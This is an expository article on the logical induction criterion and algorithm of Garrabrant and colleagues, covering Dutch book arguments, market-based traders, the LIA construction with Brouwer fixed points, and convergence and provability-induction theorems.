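# Logical induction: the criterion, algorithm and theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues (2016)

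## Uncertainty about logical facts and the logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. Writers on probability have known about this problem since at least 1950. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where traders buy and sell bets on mathematical sentences, and they require that no efficient trading strategy make unlimited profit from those prices at limited risk. They also found an algorithm that produces such prices. The theory belongs to both logic and epistemology.

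### Doubt about a digit of π

Someone trying to guess a computer's output can be uncertain in two ways. Their uncertainty is empirical if the computer's input depends on a coin toss they haven't seen. It is logical if they know exactly what the computer does, such as working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but haven't done the calculation. They could find the digit by reasoning alone, but someone would have to look at the coin to learn how it landed. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty.

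Probability theory deals well with the coin, and Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising a probability when an observation comes in. The digit is harder. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By one law of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case where A does. Suppose φ is true. Then φ follows from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, and so does the implication "if 1+1=2, then φ". A reasoner who respects probability theory must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces the probability of φ down to zero. The only permissible probabilities are therefore 1 and 0, and someone who has not calculated the digit cannot tell which is right. A probability of about one in ten seems sensible, but it breaks the law whether φ is true or false.

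The axioms of probability describe a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This is the problem of logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace its recognition to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Several writers have proposed versions of a natural repair, which is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. But this does not determine which probabilities to assign before the proof is found, when they would be useful.

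### The Dutch book argument and its weakenings

The best-known defence of the laws of probability as a standard, even though nobody can obey them in full, is based on betting. It goes back to works by Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). In this argument, a person's probability for a statement is the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person would accept individually at those prices but that together guarantee them a loss. According to the argument, anyone whose prices violate the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book, and a rational person would not be.

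The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how the bookie profits when someone's prices violate each probability axiom. If a bettor prices a ticket above $1, the bookie sells it to them, and they lose money because it pays at most $1. If their price is negative, they pay the bookie to take the ticket and may owe a dollar on top. If they price a logical truth at 80 cents, the bookie buys the ticket and is certain to collect a dollar. The bookie can also exploit violations of the addition law. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a bettor prices A at 30 cents, B at 30 cents and "A or B" at 50 cents. The bookie sells them the separate tickets for 60 cents and buys the combined ticket for 50. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor loses 10 cents.

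The same argument applies to the digit of π when the price of φ is 10 cents. A bookie who has run the calculation knows whether the digit is a 7. If it is, the bookie buys tickets at 10 cents and makes 90 cents on each. If it is not, the bookie sells tickets at 10 cents and keeps the money. The gain is certain, as a Dutch book requires, because the digit could not have been different. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that such a bookie needs logical and mathematical skill, but no more knowledge of matters of fact than the victim has. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a single logical fact that the bookie knows and the reasoner does not is enough for a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid them all. This is far too harsh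 as a test of rationality, since anyone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would fail it.

Good had already suggested weakening the axioms so that they could apply to limited reasoners. Ian Hacking made a more detailed attempt in 1967, replacing logical possibility in the axioms with "personal possibility". A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. A person can therefore know p, know that p implies q, know that the inference is valid, and still not know q, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". The weakened axioms require probability 1 only for sentences the person knows to be true. Hacking limits the Dutch book argument in the same way, by requiring that the bookie know no more than the bettor about logic or the world.

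Eells thought that this conceded too much. If the bookie knows only what the bettor knows, a bettor who has not noticed an inconsistency in their own prices passes the test, because the bookie has not noticed it either. The test then requires only that people not be aware of their own incoherence. Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal, which requires a reasoner to be certain of every truth of a limited "local" language, for instance every statement that is true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine, but not of other logical truths. Some of these statements are so long that nobody could recognise them as true, Eells argued, while "for all x, if x is F then x is F" falls outside the local language, so the reasoner need not be certain of it.

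Both failures are about complexity, and Eells concluded that which logical facts a rational person must see, and which they may miss, should depend on how complex those facts are. He did not say how to measure that complexity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that computational complexity, the theory of how many steps a calculation takes, has to play a part in any answer. Garrabrant and colleagues took up that idea by limiting the bookie's computation. A reasoner may miss any particular logical fact for any length of time, provided that no bookie with modest computing power can keep profiting from its mistakes forever.

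### Proofs, prices and plausible worlds

A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms used to prove sentences. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

Garrabrant and colleagues model the time it takes to find proofs with a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of sentences Dₙ on each day n. Each list contains everything on the previous one, and a "day" is a step with no fixed length. For PA, Dₙ can be the set of all theorems that have a proof of at most n characters. They suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The reasoner sees the database as it grows and tries to assign reasonable probabilities to sentences that are not in it yet.

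Those opinions take the form of a market, which is a computable sequence of daily price lists. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is a rational number between 0 and 1. One can read it as the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, or as the price in dollars of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner must both buy and sell shares at these prices. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a market may price both φ and "not φ" at 90 cents, or "1+1=2" at 5 cents.

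Garrabrant and colleagues have the reasoner write its beliefs out as an explicit list, because a theory of limited reasoning must distinguish what a reasoner already knows from what it has the means to find out. They illustrate the difference with sums of ones. Most people know that 1+1 and 1+1+1+1 are even, but they have to stop and count to tell whether a sum of several dozen ones is even. The list is like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On the nth day, the reasoner fills in the nth column with whatever it has worked out by then.

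The definitions use worlds to value a share whose sentence is still unproved. A world is any assignment of true or false to every sentence in the language. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" (so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are) and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Until 1+1=2 is proved, it is false in some plausible world. The definition allows this because, if it admitted only worlds fully consistent with PA, judging a bet would require the omniscience that logical induction sets out to avoid. A computer can check whether an assignment respects "and", "or" and "not" on any finite collection of sentences. As Dₙ grows, it rules out more worlds, and for a suitable deductive process the worlds that are plausible on every day are exactly those consistent with PA.

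### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n names some sentences and gives, for each of them, a formula for how many shares to buy. The formula may refer to any price up to and including that day's, and its ingredients are prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that can never divide by zero. A negative result means selling, which the trader may do without owning any shares: it takes the money now and owes $1 per share if the sentence is true. Fractions of a share are allowed. If the strategy buys ξ₁ shares of φ₁, ξ₂ shares of φ₂ and so on, the whole trade is

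Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where each bracket means "gain a share and hand over its current price".

One of the paper's strategies compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", a sentence with the same truth value in every plausible world. It buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the trader buys a fifth of a share of φ for 8 cents and sells a fifth of a share of "not not φ" for 12. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 4 cents regardless of what φ is about or whether it is true.

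Every part of these formulas is continuous, so a small change in a price causes only a small change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues require continuity because their algorithm sets prices in response to orders that depend on those prices. Continuity ensures that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another will do neither at some price in between.

After n days a trader has some amount of cash, possibly negative, and a collection of shares, some of them owed. Its net worth in a given world is the cash plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for every such share it owes. Now collect the net worth of the trader on every day, in every world that was plausible on that day:

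{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …; W plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set of numbers is bounded below but not above. Bounded below means that the trader is never down by more than some fixed sum, say $100, on any day in any plausible world. Not bounded above means that for any sum, there is a day and a plausible world in which the trader is ahead by more than that.

Under this definition, a trader that makes a million dollars and then stops has not exploited the market, so a market can satisfy the criterion even if its prices are badly wrong for a long time. A gambler who pays 10 cents every day for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" does not exploit the market if the digits behave like random draws, because the gambler's losses would then have no limit. The trader needs large gains only in some plausible worlds, but its losses must be limited in all of them.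 For example, a trader that spends a dollar in total on an ever-growing number of shares in a sentence that is never refuted exploits the market.

### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, summarizes the criterion as "no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit".

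"Efficiently computable" means that a computer can produce the trader's strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. With a bound of n², the computer can take a trillion steps on day one million. It does not need to calculate the market's prices, because the strategy consists of formulas that take those prices as inputs.

The traders' computing power has to be limited somehow. Without a limit, a trader could, like de Finetti's bookie, work out any digit of π before betting on it. It could also run the market's pricing program in advance and bet on sentences constructed to make the resulting price wrong, so every computable market would be exploitable by some such trader. The choice of polynomial time matters less. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because polynomial-time procedures can be combined into further polynomial-time procedures, and they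 note that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The limit applies only to the traders. The market must be computable, but it may take far longer to compute its prices than any trader takes to compute its orders, and the algorithm that proves logical inductors exist relies heavily on this.

### Two markets that fail

Suppose the theory is PA and a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever. A trader buys one share a day. The proof reaches the database on day 10, and nothing earlier settles the question. The trader's net worth then changes as follows.

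| Day | Shares held | Spent so far | Net worth, worst plausible world | Net worth, best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

Up to day 9, there is a plausible world in which 1+1=2 is false and all the shares are worthless, but from day 10 there is no such world. Each further purchase costs 50 cents and brings in a share worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having never been down more than $4.50. A later proof would raise the possible loss by 50 cents for each day of delay, but the loss would remain finite, so the trader would still exploit the market. To prevent this, the price must rise towards $1 fast enough that the daily discounts from $1 add up to a finite total. If the discount started at 50 cents and halved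 every day, for example, this trader could never make more than a dollar.

In that example the reasoner is like a shopkeeper who pays out a dollar per share when the proof comes in. The comparison fails in the other example from Garrabrant and colleagues, because no proof of either sentence ever comes in. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. An undecidable sentence and its negation would do. The market sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of each. At first there may be a plausible world in which both sentences are false and the $5 is lost. Once "φ or ψ" enters the database, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market holds its prices, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least $5 each time.

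Yet neither φ nor ψ ever appears in the database, so no share of either ever pays out. The trader profits only in the valuation by plausible worlds. Still, the profit reflects a real mistake in the prices, which give φ and ψ a combined probability of at most 50% when it is provable that one of them is true. A definition that counted only cash payouts would not rule out such prices. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets the criterion constrain probabilities even for sentences that the axioms will never settle.

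### What the authors asked for

Before stating the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their theory to meet only two of these: a computer can carry out the method, and nobody can in practice run a Dutch book against it. Ten more followed as theorems.

Some of the ten are about consistency. The reasoner's probabilities should approach full coherence, in the sense Haim Gaifman formalised in 1964, and should be roughly coherent along the way. Others are about learning. When a reasoner knows nothing better, it should judge a claim by how often similar claims are true, so it should give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10%. About 30% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 30% should be true. Given enough time, it should perform as well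 as an idealised universal predictor, and its conditional probabilities should approximately obey Bayes' theorem. It should not be certain of anything that lacks a proof, and it should give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list. The remaining two are about the reasoner itself. It should know what it currently believes, and it should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

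Garrabrant and colleagues take the fact that all ten properties follow from the criterion as evidence that it captures part of what good reasoning about logical facts is. They compare this to the case for probability theory, which also rests partly on how much follows from the single demand to avoid Dutch books. Coherence in the limit adds less to the argument than some of the other properties. It is close to the old Dutch book theorem, and they prove it by translating the old arguments into the language of traders, so it would have been surprising if it had failed. Most of the evidence comes from the results on going by frequencies for the digits of π and trusting one's own later judgement, because these have no such obvious link to betting losses.

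## How the algorithm sets prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can satisfy the criterion by constructing one. Their algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices at which one given trader makes almost nothing, Budgeter caps a trader's losses, and TradingFirm merges all efficient traders into one. Each day, the algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm.

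### Setting prices against one trader

Each day, MarketMaker receives the trader's strategy before it sets prices. Because the strategy is a formula, MarketMaker can calculate what the trader would order at any prices, and it looks for prices at which the trader cannot profit from those orders.

Start with any list of prices for the sentences in the strategy. Raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number the trader would sell. If a price passes 1, cut it to 1, and if it drops below 0, raise it to 0. For a single sentence with price p and an order of T(p) shares, the new price is

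max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule still maps every price list to a price list. This map is continuous because the orders depend continuously on prices. With k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology, states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. So the rule leaves at least one price list unchanged.

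At that price list, the day's trades make no profit in any world, plausible or not. The adjustment leaves these prices unchanged, yet it would raise the price of any sentence the trader buys unless that price were already 1. The trader therefore pays $1 for a share worth at most $1. If it sells, the price must likewise be 0, so it receives nothing for a share that may cost it $1.

Suppose two traders trade shares in a single sentence. At a price of p dollars, one buys 2(0.9 − p) shares and the other buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.7. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4. This price is a weighted average of 90 cents and 30 cents, the prices at which the two traders would stop trading. The first trader's price counts double because its order changes twice as much for the same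 change in p.

If a trader buys one share a day at any price, the adjustment raises every price below $1. The only fixed point is therefore $1, which the trader pays for every share. If a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, there would be no fixed point, because the adjustment would move every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0. The continuity rule excludes such traders.

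When there are many sentences, MarketMaker has to find all their prices together, because an order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) compares this dependence to what economists call cross-elasticity of demand.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find it. Repeating the adjustment may not reach one. In the example with two traders, a starting price of 60 cents goes to 90, then 30, then 100, then 10, then alternates between 100 and 10 forever. The exact fixed point may also be irrational, but a market's prices must be rational.

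MarketMaker therefore uses an approximation. The most that the trader could gain in any world changes continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point keep it below any chosen positive amount. On day n, MarketMaker goes through all rational price lists one by one until it finds one at which the trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It can check each list in finite time, because only the truth values of the k traded sentences matter, and these have at most 2ᵏ combinations. For instance, at 60 cents the two traders above would together buy 0.3 of a share and could gain 12 cents. That price passes on the first three days, when the limits are 50, 25 and 12.5 cents, but fails on day 4, when the limit is 6.25 cents.

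The limits add up to less than a dollar, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never passes 1. The trader can never be more than $1 ahead, so it does not exploit the market.

### Capping losses

This handles one trader, but the criterion covers every efficient trader at once. Treating the sum of their orders as a single trader does not work. Suppose one trader buys a share of "1+1=3" every day and another sells one. Their orders cancel at every price, so MarketMaker could leave the price at 50 cents forever. The seller would make 50 cents a day, and the buyer's unlimited losses would offset those winnings in the total.

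Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. On each day and for each plausible world, it compares the amount the trader could lose that day with the money it has left in that world. It then multiplies the whole trade by

the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, possible loss ÷ money left).

If a trader with a budget of $2 has not yet traded and proposes a trade that could lose $5, Budgeter scales the trade by 2/5. If the trader is already down $1 in the world where it would lose the $5, it has only $1 left there, and the factor is 1/5. Once the trader's original, unscaled orders would have used up the budget in some plausible world, Budgeter blocks all its trades from the next day on, even if a later proof eliminates that world.

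The scaled orders still depend continuously on prices, so they form a valid strategy. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader whose possible losses always stay below the budget b. A trader that exploits a market has bounded losses by definition, so its orders stay unchanged if b is large enough.

### Combining the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial, which includes every efficient trader. When TradingFirm runs a program from the list on day n, it allows only the number of steps given by the paired polynomial. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day.

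The kth trader joins on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every budget b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2, for example, has a weight of 1/32. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but TradingFirm can calculate a bound on what the trader could have lost by day n. All copies with budgets above that bound place identical orders, so TradingFirm can combine them into one term.

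The firm's total losses stay under $2. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars before weighting, so the worst possible total is

Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 · 2 = 2,

and on any given day only finitely many traders have joined.

Suppose trader k exploits some market. Joining on day k means it misses the earlier days of trading, which changes its net worth by only a finite amount. One of its copies has a large enough budget to trade freely, and that copy's winnings have no upper limit. The firm receives a fixed fraction of them, 2^(−k−b), and loses less than $2 on all the other copies combined. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the fraction is 1/32,768, so the copy must win $65,536 to cover a $2 loss. Since the copy's winnings eventually pass any amount, the firm's profits do too, and the firm also exploits the market.

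The full algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA, alternates between the two programs. TradingFirm takes the prices of all earlier days and produces a strategy for day n, and MarketMaker sets the prices for day n against that strategy. If any efficient trader exploited these prices, the firm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm's total profit never exceeds $1. So no efficient trader exploits the prices, and LIA is a logical inductor.

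The same reasoning limits how much each trader can win. The firm is never more than $1 ahead and loses less than $2 on the other traders, so a copy of trader k with a budget of $b can win at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, it is about $7.6 × 10³⁰, so the market may take a very long time to correct mispricings that trader 100 can detect.

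### Running time and waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say the algorithm is not for practical use. Each day it searches through price lists in an arbitrary order and tests each one against every relevant combination of truth values, for a growing number of traders. They give no formula for the running time, which depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. For a limited subject, they suggest a version that needs less computation. It would use a small collection of fast traders and replace the search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent. They leave it to experiment to determine whether this version would learn logical patterns in practice.

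The algorithm also has no way to prioritize particular questions. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot direct the algorithm's computation toward sentences that bear on the conjecture.

In a logical inductor, the price of every theorem approaches $1, but there may be no way to compute how many days this could take, even with a faster computer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the inductor's theory is strong enough to describe computations, as PA is, then no computable function f guarantees that the price of every theorem φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε).

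Their proof shows that such a function could be used to decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side. The first is for a proof of φ. The second is for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is still at or below 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof and the second finds nothing, because the price is above 1 − 1/b on every day after f(φ, 1/b). If φ is not a theorem, it has no proof, but its price settles at some value below $1, so the second search succeeds once b is large enough. Whichever search succeeds therefore settles whether φ is a theorem. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory, so f cannot be computable.

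*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the broader criticism that the theory provides neither upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do nor usable estimates of how much computation a given task will take.

The criterion also doesn't guarantee anything by a particular date. Changing all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero would still leave a logical inductor, as would any changes confined to finitely many days. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that a trader exploits one version of the market and build a trader that exploits the other. The new trader copies the old one but has the first version's prices for the changed days written into its program, so it places the same orders on all the other days. The two traders' net worths can then differ by at most a fixed amount, so if one has unlimited winnings, the other does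 too.

### Which markets satisfy the criterion

LIA is one logical inductor among many, and others can have much more accurate prices on a given day. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes a stronger inductor, which runs the same construction with traders that have enough time to compute a weaker inductor's prices. The weaker inductor prices some sentences near 50 cents even though the stronger one's traders can work out whether they are true. The stronger inductor's prices for these sentences approach $1 for the true ones and $0 for the false ones, so the average of the two inductors' prices comes close to 75 cents and 25 cents respectively. A trader can make about 25 cents a share against the average by buying at around 75 cents and selling at around 25, so the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor.

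Every logical inductor can be represented as a market of traders. The market contains all the budgeted efficient traders, plus one more trader who takes the opposite side of their combined orders so that trades balance at the inductor's prices. With unlimited money, the extra trader could do this for any prices. With a finite budget, it can continue only if the others' combined winnings are limited. Each budgeted trader can win only a limited amount from a logical inductor, so their combined winnings are also limited if traders later in the list have small enough weights. The construction starts from finished prices, so it characterises logical inductors but doesn't provide a new way to compute one.

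The definition tests a market against only one deductive process. Someone who knew which sentences that process would publish could write the answers into the pricing program, and the market might then satisfy the criterion without learning anything. A stricter definition would require a pricing method that works for every deductive process. LIA meets this requirement because it takes the deductive process as an input, and the proof that no efficient trader can exploit it does not depend on which sentences the process publishes.

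A price list that never changes is the simplest kind of foreknowledge, and it fails even the original criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves this with a branching tree of sentences, in which exactly one of the 2ᵐ sentences at level m is true but the theory doesn't determine which. The prices at each level must add up to $1, or another trader could profit, so at least one sentence there costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. A trader works through the tree, each day selling its shares and putting $1 into the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. When it reaches the cheap sentence at level m, its dollar buys at least 2ᵐ shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. The trader's possible gains therefore grow without limit as it moves up the levels, while its possible loss stays at $1, so it exploits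 the market.

The price of each sentence in a logical inductor converges to a limit. Together these limits form a fixed price list, so they fail the criterion even though the inductor itself satisfies it. The post takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One would count a trader's winnings only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's net worth to grow to infinity and stay high, since the trader in the proof is down a dollar most of the time and only occasionally far ahead. A comment on the post sketches an argument that fixed price lists would fail the second version too. A trader could spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth in a series of increasingly long "and" sentences, each priced at 2⁻ⁿ or less, and never sell. If every part of these sentences were true, each purchase would be worth at least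 a dollar.

### Earlier and later market models

MarketMaker's basic idea is older than logical induction. *Defensive forecasting* describes a game in which a sceptic announces a continuous betting rule, a forecaster names a probability, and then the outcome becomes known. The forecaster can always keep the sceptic's capital from growing by naming a probability at which the sceptic would not bet. If there is none, the forecaster names 1 against a sceptic who buys at every probability and 0 against one who sells at every probability. MarketMaker does the same when it prices a single sentence. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to many dimensions, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects the method to a lemma by Levin about forecasts that pass any given test of randomness.

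Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied markets where each participant bets a share of their wealth set by the Kelly rule, which is designed to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The market price is then an average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. As money moves to those who predict well, the price changes exactly as Bayes' law requires, and its long-run accuracy comes close to that of the best bettor.

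Garrabrant and colleagues see their work as extending this idea to every sentence of a formal language. Bettors in the earlier model have to predict the outcome, but these traders can profit without an opinion on whether a sentence is true, for example by comparing the prices of φ and "not not φ". Each trader can therefore contribute one small piece of logical knowledge.

Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapted the approach to an agent that must choose between options but can't work out all their consequences. In their theory, hypotheses compete by predicting rewards. The agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward are borne out. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes this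 as an auction in which the highest-bidding trader makes the decision. It treats both this theory and the logical induction criterion as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that nobody can consistently beat the market.

Oesterheld and colleagues were especially interested in cases where an agent's environment contains predictions of the agent, because assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradictions there. Games are an example, since each player tries to predict the others. The researchers prove a folk theorem (a type of result in game theory about which patterns of play can last) that describes the strategies their agents can settle on when they play each other.

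## What the prices learn about provable and refutable statements

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that the prices lack some property, then describe an efficient trader that could exploit its absence. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must have the property. The hard part is designing a trader with unlimited possible gains but limited possible losses. The theorems hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory. But a logical inductor may have any prices on finitely many days, so these theorems describe what happens eventually and never fix the price of one sentence on a given day.

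### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence φ in a logical inductor converges to a limit, written P∞(φ). If it did not, there would be a price p and a margin ε such that the price of φ fell below p − ε infinitely often and rose above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and repeat. With p at 50 cents and ε at 10 cents, the trader would buy at 40 cents or less and sell at 60 or more. Each round would bring in at least 20 cents, whether or not φ is true.

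The actual trader needs two refinements. Its orders must depend continuously on prices, so it starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns a full share by 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It also never holds more than one share. A trader who bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit on every batch, but the amount at risk would keep growing and its possible losses would have no limit. With at most one share, the trader's cash is always at least

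−p + (ε/2) · (total number of shares bought and sold so far).

The trader is therefore never down more than 50 cents in this example. If the price kept swinging, the trader would keep trading and its cash would grow without limit in every world.

The limiting prices also form a coherent probability distribution. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that probabilities are coherent if they meet three conditions: every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their separate probabilities. If the limiting prices broke the third condition, a trader could copy the bookie's trade against violations of the addition law. It would repeat the trade every day once the database had ruled out φ and ψ both being true and the prices were close to their limits.

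The waiting ends on some fixed day, so some efficient program has that day written into it. Nobody has to work out which day it is, because the criterion covers every efficient program.

Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself. A reasoner could price every sentence at $0 and raise the price to $1 only when a proof appeared. Its prices for theorems would be right in the limit, but it would never anticipate a proof. Another could price the incompatible sentences "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" at $1 each until someone ran the program.

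In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable function can give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and also obey the addition law. A logical inductor doesn't contradict this, because its daily prices are computable but need not be coherent, while its limiting prices, P∞, are coherent but not computable. Mercier and colleagues argue that probabilities a computer can only approach in the limit are useless to finite reasoners, since no finite amount of computation shows how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Their argument is about inductive logic in general, but it applies to P∞. The case for logical induction therefore rests more on how prices behave before proofs are found.

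### Prices that run ahead of proofs

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Suppose also that PA cannot prove that φₙ holds for all n. It can still prove each individual φₙ, with a proof that traces the program's run on n. Each φₙ is quick to write down however slow the program is, because it contains only the program's code and the number n.

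Garrabrant and colleagues call their result about such cases provability induction. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

If an efficiently computable sequence contains only provable sentences φₙ, then for large enough n the market's price for φₙ is close to $1 by day n, even if the database of proved sentences does not list φₙ until day 10ⁿ. If the sentences are all refutable, the price of φₙ on day n tends to $0.

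Suppose instead that the price of φₙ on day n is always 90 cents. A trader buys one share, waits for the proof, gains 10 cents and then buys a share of that day's sentence. It holds one unsettled share at a time, so it is never down more than 90 cents. If the proof of φₙ arrives on day 10ⁿ, the trader buys φ₁ on day 1 and φ₁₀ on day 10. The proof of φ₁₀ arrives on day ten billion and brings the trader's total profit to 20 cents. Its third profit comes on day 10 to the power of ten billion. Its profits still have no upper limit, so the prices fail the criterion.

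The length of the proofs therefore doesn't affect whether the market learns the pattern, but this argument gives no useful estimate of when it will. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could exploit such prices sooner, but there is still no computable deadline that holds for every theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to two mathematicians working together: Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was brilliant but often gave no proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who insisted on them. In their version, Hardy verifies enough of Ramanujan's claims to start trusting the new ones, even as the proofs get too long for him to check.

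A market that priced every sentence at $1 would price all theorems correctly, but it would not satisfy the half of the result about refutable sentences. Provability induction does not apply to a sequence that mixes true and false sentences if no efficient program can separate them.

### What "in a timely manner" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on to a sequence of sentences in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

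|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

They require an efficient program to list both the sentences and the probabilities. N can be arbitrarily large, so a market could be wrong about the first trillion sentences and still meet the definition.

Checking sentence n on day n is an arbitrary choice, but it makes little difference. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, another can efficiently list only the even-numbered ones. Provability induction applies to that list too, so eventually the price of φ₂ₙ is nearly right by day n. The same is true of the odd-numbered sentences, so the market eventually gets the prices of at least two more sentences nearly right each day. The argument also works for the sentences numbered n², which means checking sentence 1,000,000 on day 1,000, and for any other polynomial in n.

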